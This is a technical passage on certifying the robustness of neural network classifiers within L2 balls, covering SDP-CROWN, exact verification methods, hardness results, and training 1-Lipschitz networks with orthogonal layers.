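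### Why an L2 ball is harder than a box

CROWN computes the first layer's ranges and its last step exactly for an L2 ball. The looseness comes from the lines it uses to bound each unit's activation. CROWN chooses these lines from that unit's range alone, so they have to be valid even if every unit reaches the end of its range at once. That can happen when the inputs form a box, but in a ball, an input that moves one coordinate by the full radius can't move any of the others.

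Suppose that the margin is −ReLU(z₁) − … − ReLU(zₙ) and that z can be anywhere in the ball of radius 1 around zero. The true minimum is −√n, where all the coordinates are equal. Each range runs from −1 to 1, so each upper line is z/2 + 1/2, and the linear bound is

−(z₁ + … + zₙ)/2 − n/2

Its minimum over the ball is −(√n + n)/2. For 100 units this is −55, while the true minimum is −10. The ranges are exact and the triangles are as small as possible, so the gap comes from the single-neuron limit. Nearly all of the error is in the offset, −n/2, which adds up 100 worst cases that cannot occur together.

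### SDP-CROWN

Semidefinite verifiers can describe the ball directly. They write each ReLU as a set of quadratic constraints and introduce a matrix whose entries stand for products of pairs of unit values. In an exact description, this matrix would be the outer product of the vector of unit values with itself. The relaxation requires only that a larger matrix, containing both the values and their products, has no negative eigenvalues. The ball's constraint is a sum of squares, so it becomes a linear condition on the larger matrix's entries. These verifiers are often tight for L2 balls, though the triangle relaxation can be tighter when a layer has only one neuron. The computation they need grows roughly with the cube of the number of units, and Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, put the practical limit at around 10,000 units. Researchers are still developing faster solvers,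 for example in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026).

SDP-CROWN adds the ball's constraint to bound propagation, using one extra number per layer. Let z be the inputs to a layer's ReLUs, and suppose z stays within distance R of a centre ẑ. Let v be the weights collected by the backward pass for the layer's outputs. SDP-CROWN takes the slopes g from CROWN and searches for a better offset h such that v·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z + h for every z in the ball around ẑ.

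Chiu and colleagues derive the offset from a semidefinite relaxation of the layer, but one can also check it by elementary means. Inside the ball, (λ/2)(‖z − ẑ‖₂² − R²) is never positive when λ > 0, so adding it can only lower the left side of

v·ReLU(z) − g·z ≥ v·ReLU(z) − g·z + (λ/2)(‖z − ẑ‖₂² − R²)

The right side is a sum with a separate term for each unit. Each term is one quadratic for positive z_i and another for negative z_i, so its minimum is easy to find. Adding up the minima gives the offset:

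h = −½ [ λ(R² − ‖ẑ‖₂²) + (1/λ) Σ φ_i² ]

φ_i = min(v_i − g_i − λẑ_i, g_i + λẑ_i, 0)

Every positive λ gives a sound bound, so a program can optimise λ by gradient ascent together with the slopes.

If the centre is zero, the best λ gives h = −R√(Σ φ_i²), with φ_i = min(v_i − g_i, g_i, 0). CROWN's offset for the surrounding box is −R Σ|φ_i|. When the n values |φ_i| are equal, their sum is √n times the square root of the sum of their squares, so the offset can shrink by a factor of up to √n for a layer of n ReLUs. Chiu and colleagues write "one-neuron network" in their conclusion, but the factor for such a network would be 1. In the example with 100 units, the offset improves from −50 to −5, and the total bound improves from −55 to the exact value, −10. Chiu and colleagues prove that the offset is the best possible for the given slopes when the centre is zero, but they rely on experiments for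 other centres.

In the SDP-CROWN paper's worked example, the network computes −|x₁ − x₂| over the ball of radius 1 around (1, 1). SDP-CROWN improves the bound from −2, which plain CROWN gives with ranges from interval arithmetic, to −√2, which is exact. Plain CROWN also gives −√2 with ranges from backward substitution. SDP-CROWN doesn't improve the bound for the small network with classes A and B either, because both hidden units have positive weights in the margin and their lower lines have no offset to improve.

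The method needs a ball for every layer. Its standard version computes each radius by multiplying ε by the spectral norms of the preceding weight matrices, so the bound depends on the same product as the simplest Lipschitz bound. Chiu and colleagues retrained all their test networks to keep this product small. The table gives the share of 200 test images that each method certified and the time per image. For the two Lipschitz methods, the time is the total to compute the constant. "Attack limit" is the share of images that an attack failed to break, and a dash means the method was too slow to run.

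| Network, radius | Attack limit | Product of norms | LipSDP | α-CROWN | Linear programmes | SDP-CROWN | Full semidefinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 1.0 | 54% | 29% (0.02 s) | 30.5% (62 s) | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 9% (75 s) | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 53% (0.3 h) |
| MNIST, small convolutional, 0.3 | 84.5% | 77.5% (0.1 s) | 78.5% (0.9 h) | 0% (17 s) | 10% (0.6 h) | 81.5% (12 s) | – |
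| CIFAR-10, CNN-C, 24/255 | 47% | 36.5% (0.2 s) | 38.5% (1 h) | 24.5% (5.8 s) | 24.5% (0.3 h) | 42.5% (10 s) | – |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A, 24/255 | 55.5% | 39% (0.2 s) | 39% (1.7 h) | 7.5% (3.8 s) | – | 49% (12 s) | – |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional, 8/255 | 72.5% | 47.5% (1.2 s) | – | 2.5% (47 s) | – | 63.5% (73 s) | – |

SDP-CROWN certified more images than either Lipschitz method on all nine networks in the study, including one with 65,000 units. α-CROWN did worse than the plain product of norms on all nine, so using boxes loosens the bounds severely in practice. In the only direct comparison with a full semidefinite method, on the fully connected network, SDP-CROWN certified 32.5% of images and the full method certified 53%. This does not support the claim in the paper's abstract that SDP-CROWN is close to full semidefinite methods in tightness. Branch and bound with cutting planes certified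 41% on the same network, taking about three minutes per image.

These tests record only whether every margin stays positive, so someone who needs a probability should keep the margin bounds themselves.

### Networks with large Lipschitz constants

A ball describes a layer's inputs poorly if the weight matrix stretches some directions much more than others. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5), from the SDP-CROWN paper, turns the unit disc into a tilted ellipse with half-axes of 1.62 and 0.62. A disc around this ellipse must have radius at least 1.62, so it is at least 2.6 times too wide in the narrow direction. (The radius and half-axes that the paper prints for its enclosing shapes are too small to contain the ellipse.) An ellipse with horizontal and vertical axes fits better, but it cannot tilt. In the small network, the mismatch between the ball and the inputs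 is as large as it can be, because the two hidden inputs t and −t always lie on a line.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a version of SDP-CROWN that keeps the tilted shape. The paper distinguishes geometric loss, which comes from enclosing the possible values of z in too large a set, from functional loss, which comes from using a poor linear bound over that set. α-CROWN has no functional loss over its boxes, but the boxes are large. The 2025 method uses smaller sets but reuses the slopes that α-CROWN computed for boxes. The new method adds the constraint that z must equal Wx + b for some x in the previous layer's set, and optimises the slopes freely.

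The extra constraint requires a number σ no smaller than the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of the form Wᵀ diag(λ) W, where λ now has one entry per unit. Finding the best λ and σ exactly requires solving a large semidefinite programme at every step. It takes less computation to set σ to the largest row sum, where each row's sum is its diagonal entry plus the absolute values of its other entries. This value is never below the largest eigenvalue, and rescaling the coordinates can bring it closer. The method suits convolutional layers because the matrix entry for two different pixels is non-zero only if some filter window covers both.

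On the nine networks from the 2025 study, the new method certified between 2 and 11.5 percentage points more images than SDP-CROWN. The gains were larger on five networks that nobody had trained for a small Lipschitz constant:

| Network, training, radius | Product of norms | Attack limit | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary, 0.15 | 1,132 | 98% | 3% | 42% | 69% |
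| MNIST, attacked images, 0.25 | 514 | 98.5% | 0% | 33% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, 8/255 | 325 | 75.5% | 5% | 34.5% | 51.5% |
| CIFAR-10, attacked images, 32/255 | 632 | 63.5% | 0.5% | 9% | 39.5% |
| CIFAR-10, attacked images, 32/255 (second network) | 446 | 53% | 0.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% |

The Lipschitz bound from the product of the layers' norms certified no images on any of these networks. The new method took between 4 and 25 seconds per image, and adding branch and bound raised its results to between 42% and 96.5%. On these networks, the method applied the new constraint only to the first layer, where the shape is exact. The networks are small, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The method handles only ReLUs.

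For the fully connected MNIST network at radius 1.0, Chiu and colleagues report an attack limit of 50.5%, but the full semidefinite method had earlier certified 53%. They describe the network and settings as the same. If the test images were also the same, some of the certificates or some of the attacks must be wrong.

### When a Lipschitz bound is better

If no unit is undecided, the network is linear over the ball and bound propagation returns the exact minimum of each margin, so no Lipschitz bound can be tighter at small enough radii. Bound propagation can also be tighter at larger radii when the margin's direction of change matters, as in the small network at radius 3. But every undecided unit with a negative weight adds an offset, and wider ranges in one layer widen the ranges in the next. In the tests of both SDP-CROWN papers, α-CROWN's margin bounds fell much faster than SDP-CROWN's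 as the radius grew.

For a network with a small Lipschitz constant and an L2 radius at which many units are undecided, the product of norms is usually a better choice than α-CROWN. On the large CIFAR-10 network, it certified 47.5% of the images after a single 1.2-second calculation, while α-CROWN took 47 seconds per image and certified 2.5%. SDP-CROWN is worth the extra time on such networks. On ordinary networks, the product of norms is useless at these radii and α-CROWN is nearly useless, leaving the semidefinite variants or exact search.

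## Computing the exact minimum

An exact method divides the ball into parts where the problem is simple enough to solve exactly, and its running time depends mostly on how many parts it must examine. With two classes, the exact minimum of the margin gives the exact minimum class probability, because the sigmoid is an increasing function. With more classes, most exact methods return only the minimum of one margin, or only its sign, so finding the minimum probability takes further work.

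### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier has no hidden layers, so each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. With two classes, the formula for the minimum of a linear function over a ball gives the exact answer:

p_min = sigmoid(m(x) − ε‖w_y − w_j‖₂)

With more classes, the lowest probability occurs where the sum of exp(−m_j) over the rivals is highest. This sum is a convex function of the input, so it reaches its maximum over the ball on the surface. A worst input therefore lies at distance exactly ε from x, but the sum may have several local maxima on the surface. Suppose the input is a single number u between −1 and 1, and the two margins are 2 − u and 2.5 + u. The probability is 0.821 at u = 0, 0.786 at u = −1 and 0.715 at u = 1. Both endpoints are local minima of the probability, but only u = 1 is the global minimum.

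A simple search starts at any point v in the ball and repeatedly replaces it with

x − ε∇h(v)/‖∇h(v)‖₂

Each step of the search moves from v to the point in the ball where the tangent plane to the log-odds h at v is lowest. A linear classifier's log-odds are concave and so never rise above their tangent plane, which means no step can raise the probability. But the search can stop at a local minimum that isn't the global one. In the example, it goes from u = −0.5 to u = −1 and stays there, where the probability is 0.786. The search therefore gives only an upper bound on the minimum, as an attack does.

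Guaranteeing the minimum requires searching the ball's whole surface, which is easier when there are few classes. Only movements that change a margin matter, and with K classes these span at most K − 1 dimensions, however many pixels the picture has. A program therefore has to search a circle for three classes and a sphere in nine dimensions for ten.

### Listing the regions of a ReLU network

A ReLU network is linear wherever the same units stay active, so one can list these activation regions and minimize over each one. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds the regions layer by layer. Within each region found so far, the input to each unit in the next layer is a linear function of the network's input, so the unit switches on or off along a hyperplane. The algorithm divides the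 region along these hyperplanes, discards pieces with no interior, and stores the linear function for each remaining piece.

In d dimensions, n flat cuts create on the order of n^d pieces at most. For a network with ℓ weight matrices and at most n units per hidden layer, the whole procedure takes time

n^((ℓ−1)d) · poly(N)

where N is the number of bits needed to write down the problem and poly(N) is some fixed power of N. With two inputs, 20 units make at most 211 pieces, so two hidden layers of 20 units make at most 44,521. With ten inputs, a single layer of 20 units can already make 616,666.

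Froese and colleagues consider input sets with flat sides. To handle an L2 ball, one can add it as a constraint in each region, and minimising a linear margin over the overlap is still a convex problem. This gives the lowest probability itself when there are two classes. With more classes, the problem in each region is the same as for a linear classifier, except that the region's flat sides also constrain the input.

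GeoCert, a method from *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019), visits the regions in order of their distance from x. It keeps a list of the region walls and decision boundaries it has reached, and always takes the one nearest to x next. If that is a region wall, the search crosses it. If it is a decision boundary, its distance is the exact certified radius. If the user stops the search early, the distance reached so far is a sound lower bound on that radius.

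GeoCert computes the distance from x to the decision boundary, where the margin is 0. With two classes, a small change lets it compute the distance to the surface where the probability is τ, which is where the margin is log(τ/(1 − τ)). In the small example network, the probability of A falls to 0.6 at distance 1.595 from x, where the margin is 0.405.

Finding the L2 distance to a wall requires solving a quadratic programme, because the wall is only part of a plane. In *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification*, Fromherz, Leino and colleagues (2021) instead measure the distance to the whole plane, which takes one short formula. The plane is never further away than the wall, so the search may visit regions outside the ball but cannot miss any that the ball reaches. It sometimes finds a decision plane within the ball but no input that changes the label, and then it returns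 "unknown". The method is therefore incomplete, but it is much faster than exact search.

### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer programme leaves the choice of regions to a general solver. Each undecided ReLU has an input t between l and u, an output r, and a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ t, r ≤ ua, r ≤ t − l(1 − a)

If a is 1, these constraints force r to equal t, and if a is 0, they force r to be 0. Units that cannot switch don't need this variable. The solver first lets every a take any value from 0 to 1, which gives the triangle relaxation of the previous section. It then fixes the variables at 0 or 1, one at a time, and abandons a branch when the branch's lower bound is not below the lowest value already found.

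The L2 ball adds one constraint, Σ(x′_i − x_i)² ≤ ε², which is quadratic but convex. Commercial solvers support it and return the exact minimum of one margin, up to the solver's tolerance.

Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, used a single large constant M in place of both u and −l. If M is too large, the relaxation is very weak. With M = 10,000, a unit with input 0 can output 5,000 in the relaxation, whereas the limits −1 and 5 allow at most 0.83. They reduced M with interval arithmetic, then further by solving small mixed-integer programmes that span neighbouring layers. They also made the solver branch on units in early layers first.

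The tests of these steps used images of single handwritten digits and measured perturbations by the sum of the absolute pixel changes. For a network with four hidden layers of 50 units, six of ten questions hit the one-hour limit with interval arithmetic alone, and two did with the extra steps. On easy questions, the extra steps mainly added overhead. With them, one question about a smaller network took 328 seconds instead of 0.3.

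Cheng and colleagues also computed a harder quantity, the smallest perturbation that can make the network unsure about at least one input that it originally classified with sufficient confidence. For a driving network with 60 inputs and 70 hidden units, the computation took 37 minutes on 360 parallel threads.

Two years later, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019) verified far larger networks, with more than 100,000 ReLUs, in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. For one MNIST classifier at an L∞ radius of 0.1, they showed that an attack existed for 4.38% of the test digits and proved that none existed for the rest. Networks this large can be verified only when most units cannot switch on or off within the ball, so the total number of ReLUs is a poor predictor of solving time.

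### From margins to the probability

The exponentials in the softmax do not fit into a linear programme. Cheng and colleagues avoid them by working with ratios of probabilities:

p_i ≥ αp_j exactly when z_i ≥ z_j + ln α

A solver can use this to check whether the chosen class stays at least α times as probable as each rival, but not to find the probability itself. Cheng and colleagues write that α = 25 leaves only inputs with a probability above 0.95, which is true for two classes, where the probability is at least 25/26, but not for ten. With ten classes, the probability could be as low as 25/34, or 0.735, if each of the nine rivals were 1/25 as probable as the chosen class. Guaranteeing 0.95 would then require an α of at least 171.

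The exact minima of the margins do limit the minimum probability from both sides. If M_j is the minimum of margin j over the ball, then

1/(1 + Σ exp(−M_j)) ≤ p_min ≤ 1/(1 + max_j exp(−M_j))

The lower and upper limits on the probability's minimum differ by at most log(K − 1) in log-odds, which is 2.2 for ten classes. If all nine margins have a minimum of 3, the probability's minimum is between 0.69 and 0.95. Running the network on the inputs that minimise the margins may lower the upper limit.

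One can narrow the gap further by cutting each margin's range into pieces of width s and replacing exp(−m_j) on each piece with its chord, using binary variables to select the piece. The chord lies above the exponential, so the solver overestimates the sum and the resulting probability is a sound lower bound. Hoeffding's lemma implies that the chords lower the log-odds by at most s²/8, and therefore the probability by at most s²/32. Pieces of width 1/4 bring the bound within 0.002 of the true minimum, apart from the solver's tolerance, but a margin with a range of 8 then needs 32 pieces.

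The alternative is bisection with a yes-or-no verifier. The probability stays at or above τ throughout the ball exactly when

Σ exp(−m_j) ≤ (1 − τ)/τ

holds throughout it. Ten such tests locate the minimum to within 0.001. With two classes, the condition reduces to m ≥ log(τ/(1 − τ)), which any verifier can check. With more classes, the verifier has to handle a sum of exponentials, whereas robustness benchmarks normally contain only linear conditions on the logits.

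### Branch and bound

The fastest exact verifiers combine splitting with the bound propagation of the previous section. α,β-CROWN picks an undecided unit, creates one subproblem where the unit is on and one where it is off, and bounds the margin in each. It drops the subproblems whose bounds are high enough and splits the others again. Because bound propagation is mostly matrix multiplication, a GPU can bound many subproblems at once.

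Each split adds a constraint on the inputs, and the bound has to make use of it. In the small network at radius 3, let t = w·x′, which ranges from −1 to 5, and split on the sign of t. Where t ≥ 0, the margin equals t. Minimising t over the whole ball would still give −1 and a probability of 0.269, because the minimum lies on the wrong side of the fold. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) therefore subtracts a multiple β ≥ 0 of the quantity that the split makes non-negative:

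t ≥ t − βt wherever t ≥ 0

With β = 1, the right side is 0 for every input, so the margin is at least 0 where t ≥ 0. Where t ≤ 0, the margin is −t, and the same step gives the same lower bound. The minimum probability at radius 3 is therefore sigmoid(0) = 0.5, which the network reaches at the origin. At radius 1, t stays between 1 and 3, so no split is needed and the minimum probability is sigmoid(1) ≈ 0.731.

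The small network is unusually easy because all the weights after its first layer are non-negative. This makes the margin a convex function of the input, so a convex solver would find the minimum without any splitting.

With more than two classes, splitting ReLUs is not always enough. Even when every unit is fixed and each margin is linear, putting each margin's separate minimum into the softmax can give a loose bound. The earlier example with margins 2 − u and 2 + u has no ReLUs to split, yet the separate minima give a bound of 0.576 when the true minimum is 0.705. Dividing the range of u into two, four and eight equal pieces raises the bound to 0.665, 0.690 and 0.698. An exact method for the probability must therefore divide the inputs or the margins as well as the units.

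Verifiers usually stop as soon as every remaining bound on the margin is positive. To find the exact minimum, a verifier has to continue until its lowest bound meets the lowest value it has found in the ball. This takes longer, so the published running times understate the time needed to compute an exact probability.

α,β-CROWN left about 5% of the tests unsolved in the 2026 competition benchmark, which used L∞ balls. The evidence for L2 balls is less encouraging. On the fully connected MNIST network in the SDP-CROWN study, 13% of the images remained undecided at radius 1.0 after both branch and bound and an attack.

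### Smooth networks with limited curvature

Networks with smooth activation functions have no regions to list, but a limit on their curvature can make the L2 problem exactly solvable. Singla and Feizi (2020) develop this approach in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*. Let f be the margin, and suppose that the eigenvalues of its matrix of second derivatives never fall below −K. Instead of minimising f over the ball, one minimises

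f(x′) + (η/2)(‖x′ − x‖₂² − ε²)

over all inputs. The added term is never positive inside the ball, so for any η ≥ 0 the result is a sound lower bound on the minimum of f. If η is at least K, the term's upward curvature cancels any downward curvature of f. The sum is then convex, and gradient descent can find its lowest point. If that point lies at distance exactly ε from x, the added term is zero there and the bound equals the true minimum.

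When the eigenvalues never exceed K either, a suitable η exists for every small enough radius. Let b be the length of the gradient at x. At the lowest point for a given η, at distance r from x, the gradient of f has length ηr. It also has length at least b − Kr, because the gradient cannot change faster than K. So r is at least b/(η + K), which approaches b/(2K) as η falls towards K. As η grows, r shrinks continuously towards zero. The method therefore gives the exact minimum whenever

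ε < b/(2K)

Applying the same method to the log-odds solves for the probability directly. The log-odds have more curvature than the margins because the rivals' shares q_j change with the input. If every margin has curvature at most K and the logits have Lipschitz constant L, the log-odds have curvature at most K + L²/2. With two classes, the L²/2 term disappears.

In the linear example with margins 2 − u and 2.5 + u, the log-odds have slope −0.245 at the centre and curvature at most 1, so the condition guarantees an exact answer up to radius 0.12. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and trying different values of η shows that the method works up to radius 0.77.

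In practice, K is hard to bound tightly. Singla and Feizi compute a bound on this curvature from the weights, but like the product of norms, it can be very large for ordinary networks. They therefore penalise the bound during training and report results for MNIST networks of two to four layers.

### Searching the inputs with a Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant can also lead to the exact minimum if one evaluates the network at more than one point. On a line, suppose that f has the values f(a) and f(b) at two points and Lipschitz constant L. Between them, f is never lower than

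(f(a) + f(b))/2 − L(b − a)/2

The search evaluates f at the point where this bound occurs, splits the interval there, and continues with whichever interval has the lowest bound. It stops when the lowest bound is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest value of f found so far.

On the small network, the margin along the direction of w at radius 3 is |t| for t from −1 to 5, so its values at the ends are 1 and 5. The formula gives a lower bound of 3 − 3 = 0 at t = 0, where the margin is in fact 0. Three evaluations therefore give the exact minimum probability of 0.5, whereas the same constant of 1 gave a bound of 0.269 from the centre alone.

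*Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) introduced DeepGO, which extends the search to several inputs by nesting one line search inside another. DeepGO needs only function values and a Lipschitz constant, so it can minimise the softmax output itself, for any number of classes and any common activation function. The result is sound only if the constant is a true upper bound on the function's slope. A constant estimated from slopes measured during the search would have the same weakness as CLEVER's.

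The number of evaluations hardly depends on the size of the network but grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For a probability with Lipschitz constant 1/4, a ball of radius 3 and a tolerance of 0.01, a plain grid over the box around the ball needs about 11,000 points with two inputs and more than 10²³ with ten. An adaptive search skips much of the box but still cannot handle all the pixels of a photograph.

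### How hard the problem is

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. In this paper's version of the problem, the task is to decide whether any input satisfies a given list of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired flaws in that proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time.

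Finding the exact minimum is still NP-hard when the inputs form an L2 ball rather than a set defined by linear conditions. Froese and colleagues study positivity, which asks whether a network with one output is positive for any input. This problem is NP-hard with one hidden layer, even when all the added constants are zero. Without those constants, halving the input halves the output, so a network that is positive anywhere is positive somewhere in every ball around the origin. If the output is the rival class's logit minus the chosen class's, a positive output means that the chosen class's probability is below 1/2. Deciding whether a two-class probability falls below 1/2 in an L2 ball is therefore NP-hard.

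Positivity could be NP-hard and still be easy for networks with few inputs. For example, an algorithm with running time 2^d · N², where d is the number of inputs, would be fast for small d even on large networks. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or in the class FPT, if it has an algorithm whose running time is some function of d times a fixed power of N. Froese and colleagues prove that positivity is W[1]-hard in d, so it is not fixed-parameter tractable unless the class W[1] equals FPT, which most researchers doubt.

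The proof encodes a graph problem as a network. Each node of the graph has one of k colours, and the problem is to decide whether one can choose a node of each colour so that every two chosen nodes are joined by an edge. The network has one input per colour. Each node is assigned a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of numbers have the same sum. One group of hidden units adds 1 to the output when an input equals the number of a node of its colour. Another adds 1 when two inputs have the same sum as the numbers of two joined nodes. The output reaches k + k(k − 1)/2 only if the inputs correspond to k nodes that are all joined to each other, and is otherwise at least 1 lower. For three colours, the maximum output is 6 if a suitable triangle exists and at most 5 if it doesn't, so after subtracting 5, the output can be positive exactly when the triangle exists.

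The same construction leads to hardness results for related problems:

- It is NP-hard and W[1]-hard to approximate the maximum of a network with one hidden layer over a flat-sided region, within any multiplicative factor.
- It is NP-hard and W[1]-hard to compute the Lipschitz constant of a network with one hidden layer exactly. Scaman and Virmaux had proved NP-hardness for the L2 norm, and Froese and colleagues cover every Lp norm.
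- With two hidden layers, even approximating the Lipschitz constant within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard and W[1]-hard.
- With an unlimited number of layers, positivity and both approximation problems are NP-hard even for a network with a single input.

Some special cases are easier. If all the weights after the first layer are non-negative, as in the small network, computing the Lipschitz constant for L1 distances takes polynomial time. For L∞ distances, the time is 2^d times a polynomial.

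### What the refuted hypothesis supported

Froese and colleagues also concluded that listing the regions is essentially the best possible method. They showed that if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) holds, then for any fixed number of layers, no algorithm has running time ρ(d) · N^o(d), where ρ is any function and o(d) is an exponent that grows more slowly than d. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. It states that for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn).

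ETH is false. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm whose exponent grows only as n log log n/√(log n), as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, and both companies' proofs have versions in the proof-checking language Lean. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation.

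The claims about verification depend on different assumptions, so the refutation affects them differently:

| Claim | Assumption | Status now |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm for exact verification | P ≠ NP | Unchanged |
| Positivity, the maximum and Lipschitz constants are not fixed-parameter tractable in d | FPT ≠ W[1] | Still stands, but ETH no longer supports the assumption |
| No algorithm with time ρ(d) · N^o(d) | ETH | No longer supported |
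| No useful polynomial-time approximation of L1 and L∞ Lipschitz constants | ETH as first stated, but P ≠ NP is enough | Unchanged |

The last row concerns a theorem of Jordan and Dimakis, who showed that even approximation to within a factor of nearly the size of the network's description is computationally intractable. They assumed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), but Froese and colleagues state the result as NP-hardness.

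The refutation removes the proof that enumeration is optimal, but it does not provide a faster algorithm. The construction from graphs is still valid, so any verifier with running time ρ(d) · N^o(d) would also find cliques of k nodes, sets in which every two nodes are joined, in time ρ(k) · n^o(k) for some function ρ. The refutation does not provide a clique algorithm this fast, and Fortnow notes that the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true. One could therefore assume directly that no such clique algorithm exists and reach the same conclusion. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch suggests a weaker replacement for ETH, that for some c between 0 and 1 no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c). Someone would have to work through the reductions again to find out what this implies for verification.

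The new algorithm also does not speed up existing verifiers that rely on exhaustive search. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that, with the algorithm's settings, it is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Translating another problem into 3-SAT can also add so many variables that the gain disappears, as Fortnow points out for the travelling salesman problem.

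## Training networks for which the cheap bound is tight

Ordinary training makes the quickly computed bounds useless because it rewards large margins, whatever the Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 multiplies every margin by 10, which lowers the training loss on every correctly classified input. It also multiplies the Lipschitz constant by 10, so the certified radius stays the same. A network's output can also change quickly near the decision boundary. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues point out in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) that a larger margin in the logits then need not mean a larger distance to the boundary in input space.

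Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary image classifier, ResNet-56, around one CIFAR-10 photograph. The margin is 10.2 at the photograph, so the network gives the class a probability above 0.999. The margin falls to 0 within a distance of about 0.07, so no sound method can prove a probability above 0.5 over a ball of that radius. A network built to have a small Lipschitz constant had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph. Training therefore has to raise the true minimum as well as bring the easily computed bound close to it.

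### Minimising the worst-case loss

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y for the correct class y. If each margin m_j is at least M_j throughout the ball, then for every input x′ in the ball

−log p_y(x′) ≤ log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(−M_j))

The right side is minus the log of a sound lower bound on the class probability, so it is an upper bound on the worst loss in the ball. If the formulas for the M_j are differentiable, training can minimise this bound instead of the ordinary loss. Wong and Kolter did so in 2018 with a linear relaxation of the ReLUs. Adversarial training instead minimises the loss at the worst input that an attack finds, so a small training loss doesn't guarantee that the worst loss in the ball is small.

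In the small example network at radius 3, the loss at x is 0.127 and the true worst loss is 0.693. CROWN's default slopes give an upper bound of 1.313.

Training on a loose bound can ruin a network. If training can rescale the logit of A in the small network to s|w·x|, with s > 0, then the margin has Lipschitz constant s and the margin bound is 2s − sε. At radius 1 the bound equals s, so training increases s and the network becomes more confident. At radius 3 it equals −s, so training shrinks s towards zero, where both classes have probability 0.5 for every input. The true minimum probability at radius 3 is 0.5 for every s, so shrinking s removes the network's confidence at x without improving the worst case.

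For L∞ balls, researchers still train on relaxations, usually with small networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses the field's standard seven-layer design. Even for L∞ balls, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports that Lipschitz-based methods lead on CIFAR-10 at the larger common radius of 8/255. For L2 balls, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing as the leading approaches.

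### Orthogonal layers

Orthogonal matrices avoid the misalignment between layers that makes the product of spectral norms loose. All the singular values of an orthogonal matrix W are 1, so ‖Wx‖₂ = ‖x‖₂ for every x. A chain of orthogonal matrices therefore preserves every distance, and the product of their norms, 1, is the chain's exact Lipschitz constant. Most 1-Lipschitz networks use orthogonal or nearly orthogonal layers.

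Dividing each matrix by its spectral norm would also make every layer 1-Lipschitz, but the smaller singular values would then shrink the gradients during training. *LipSSD* (2026), which describes a 1-Lipschitz object detector, therefore keeps all the singular values close to 1.

An ordinary gradient step on the entries of an orthogonal matrix destroys its orthogonality. Many methods therefore train an unconstrained matrix θ and compute W from it. Two common maps begin with A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. The Cayley map is

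W = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)

The transpose of W is (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. The factors all commute, so WWᵀ = I and W is orthogonal. The inverse always exists because a skew-symmetric matrix has no nonzero real eigenvalues.

The other map is the matrix exponential:

W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

The transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so this W is orthogonal too.

In two dimensions, A has rows (0, a) and (−a, 0), and both maps produce rotations. The Cayley map with a = 0.5 gives the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Its first row is w, the weight vector of the small network, and it sends x = (1.2, 1.6) to (2, 0). The exponential gives the same matrix when a = 0.927.

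A program has to cut the exponential's series short. Stopping after A²/2 gives a matrix that stretches every vector by √(1 + a⁴/4), which is 1.09 for a = 0.927, so the layer is no longer 1-Lipschitz. More terms reduce the error. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, avoid the series with

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

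This matrix reverses every direction in the span of V's columns and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged. Computing it takes no iteration, and takes less computation when V has few columns. However, a single layer cannot represent every orthogonal matrix.

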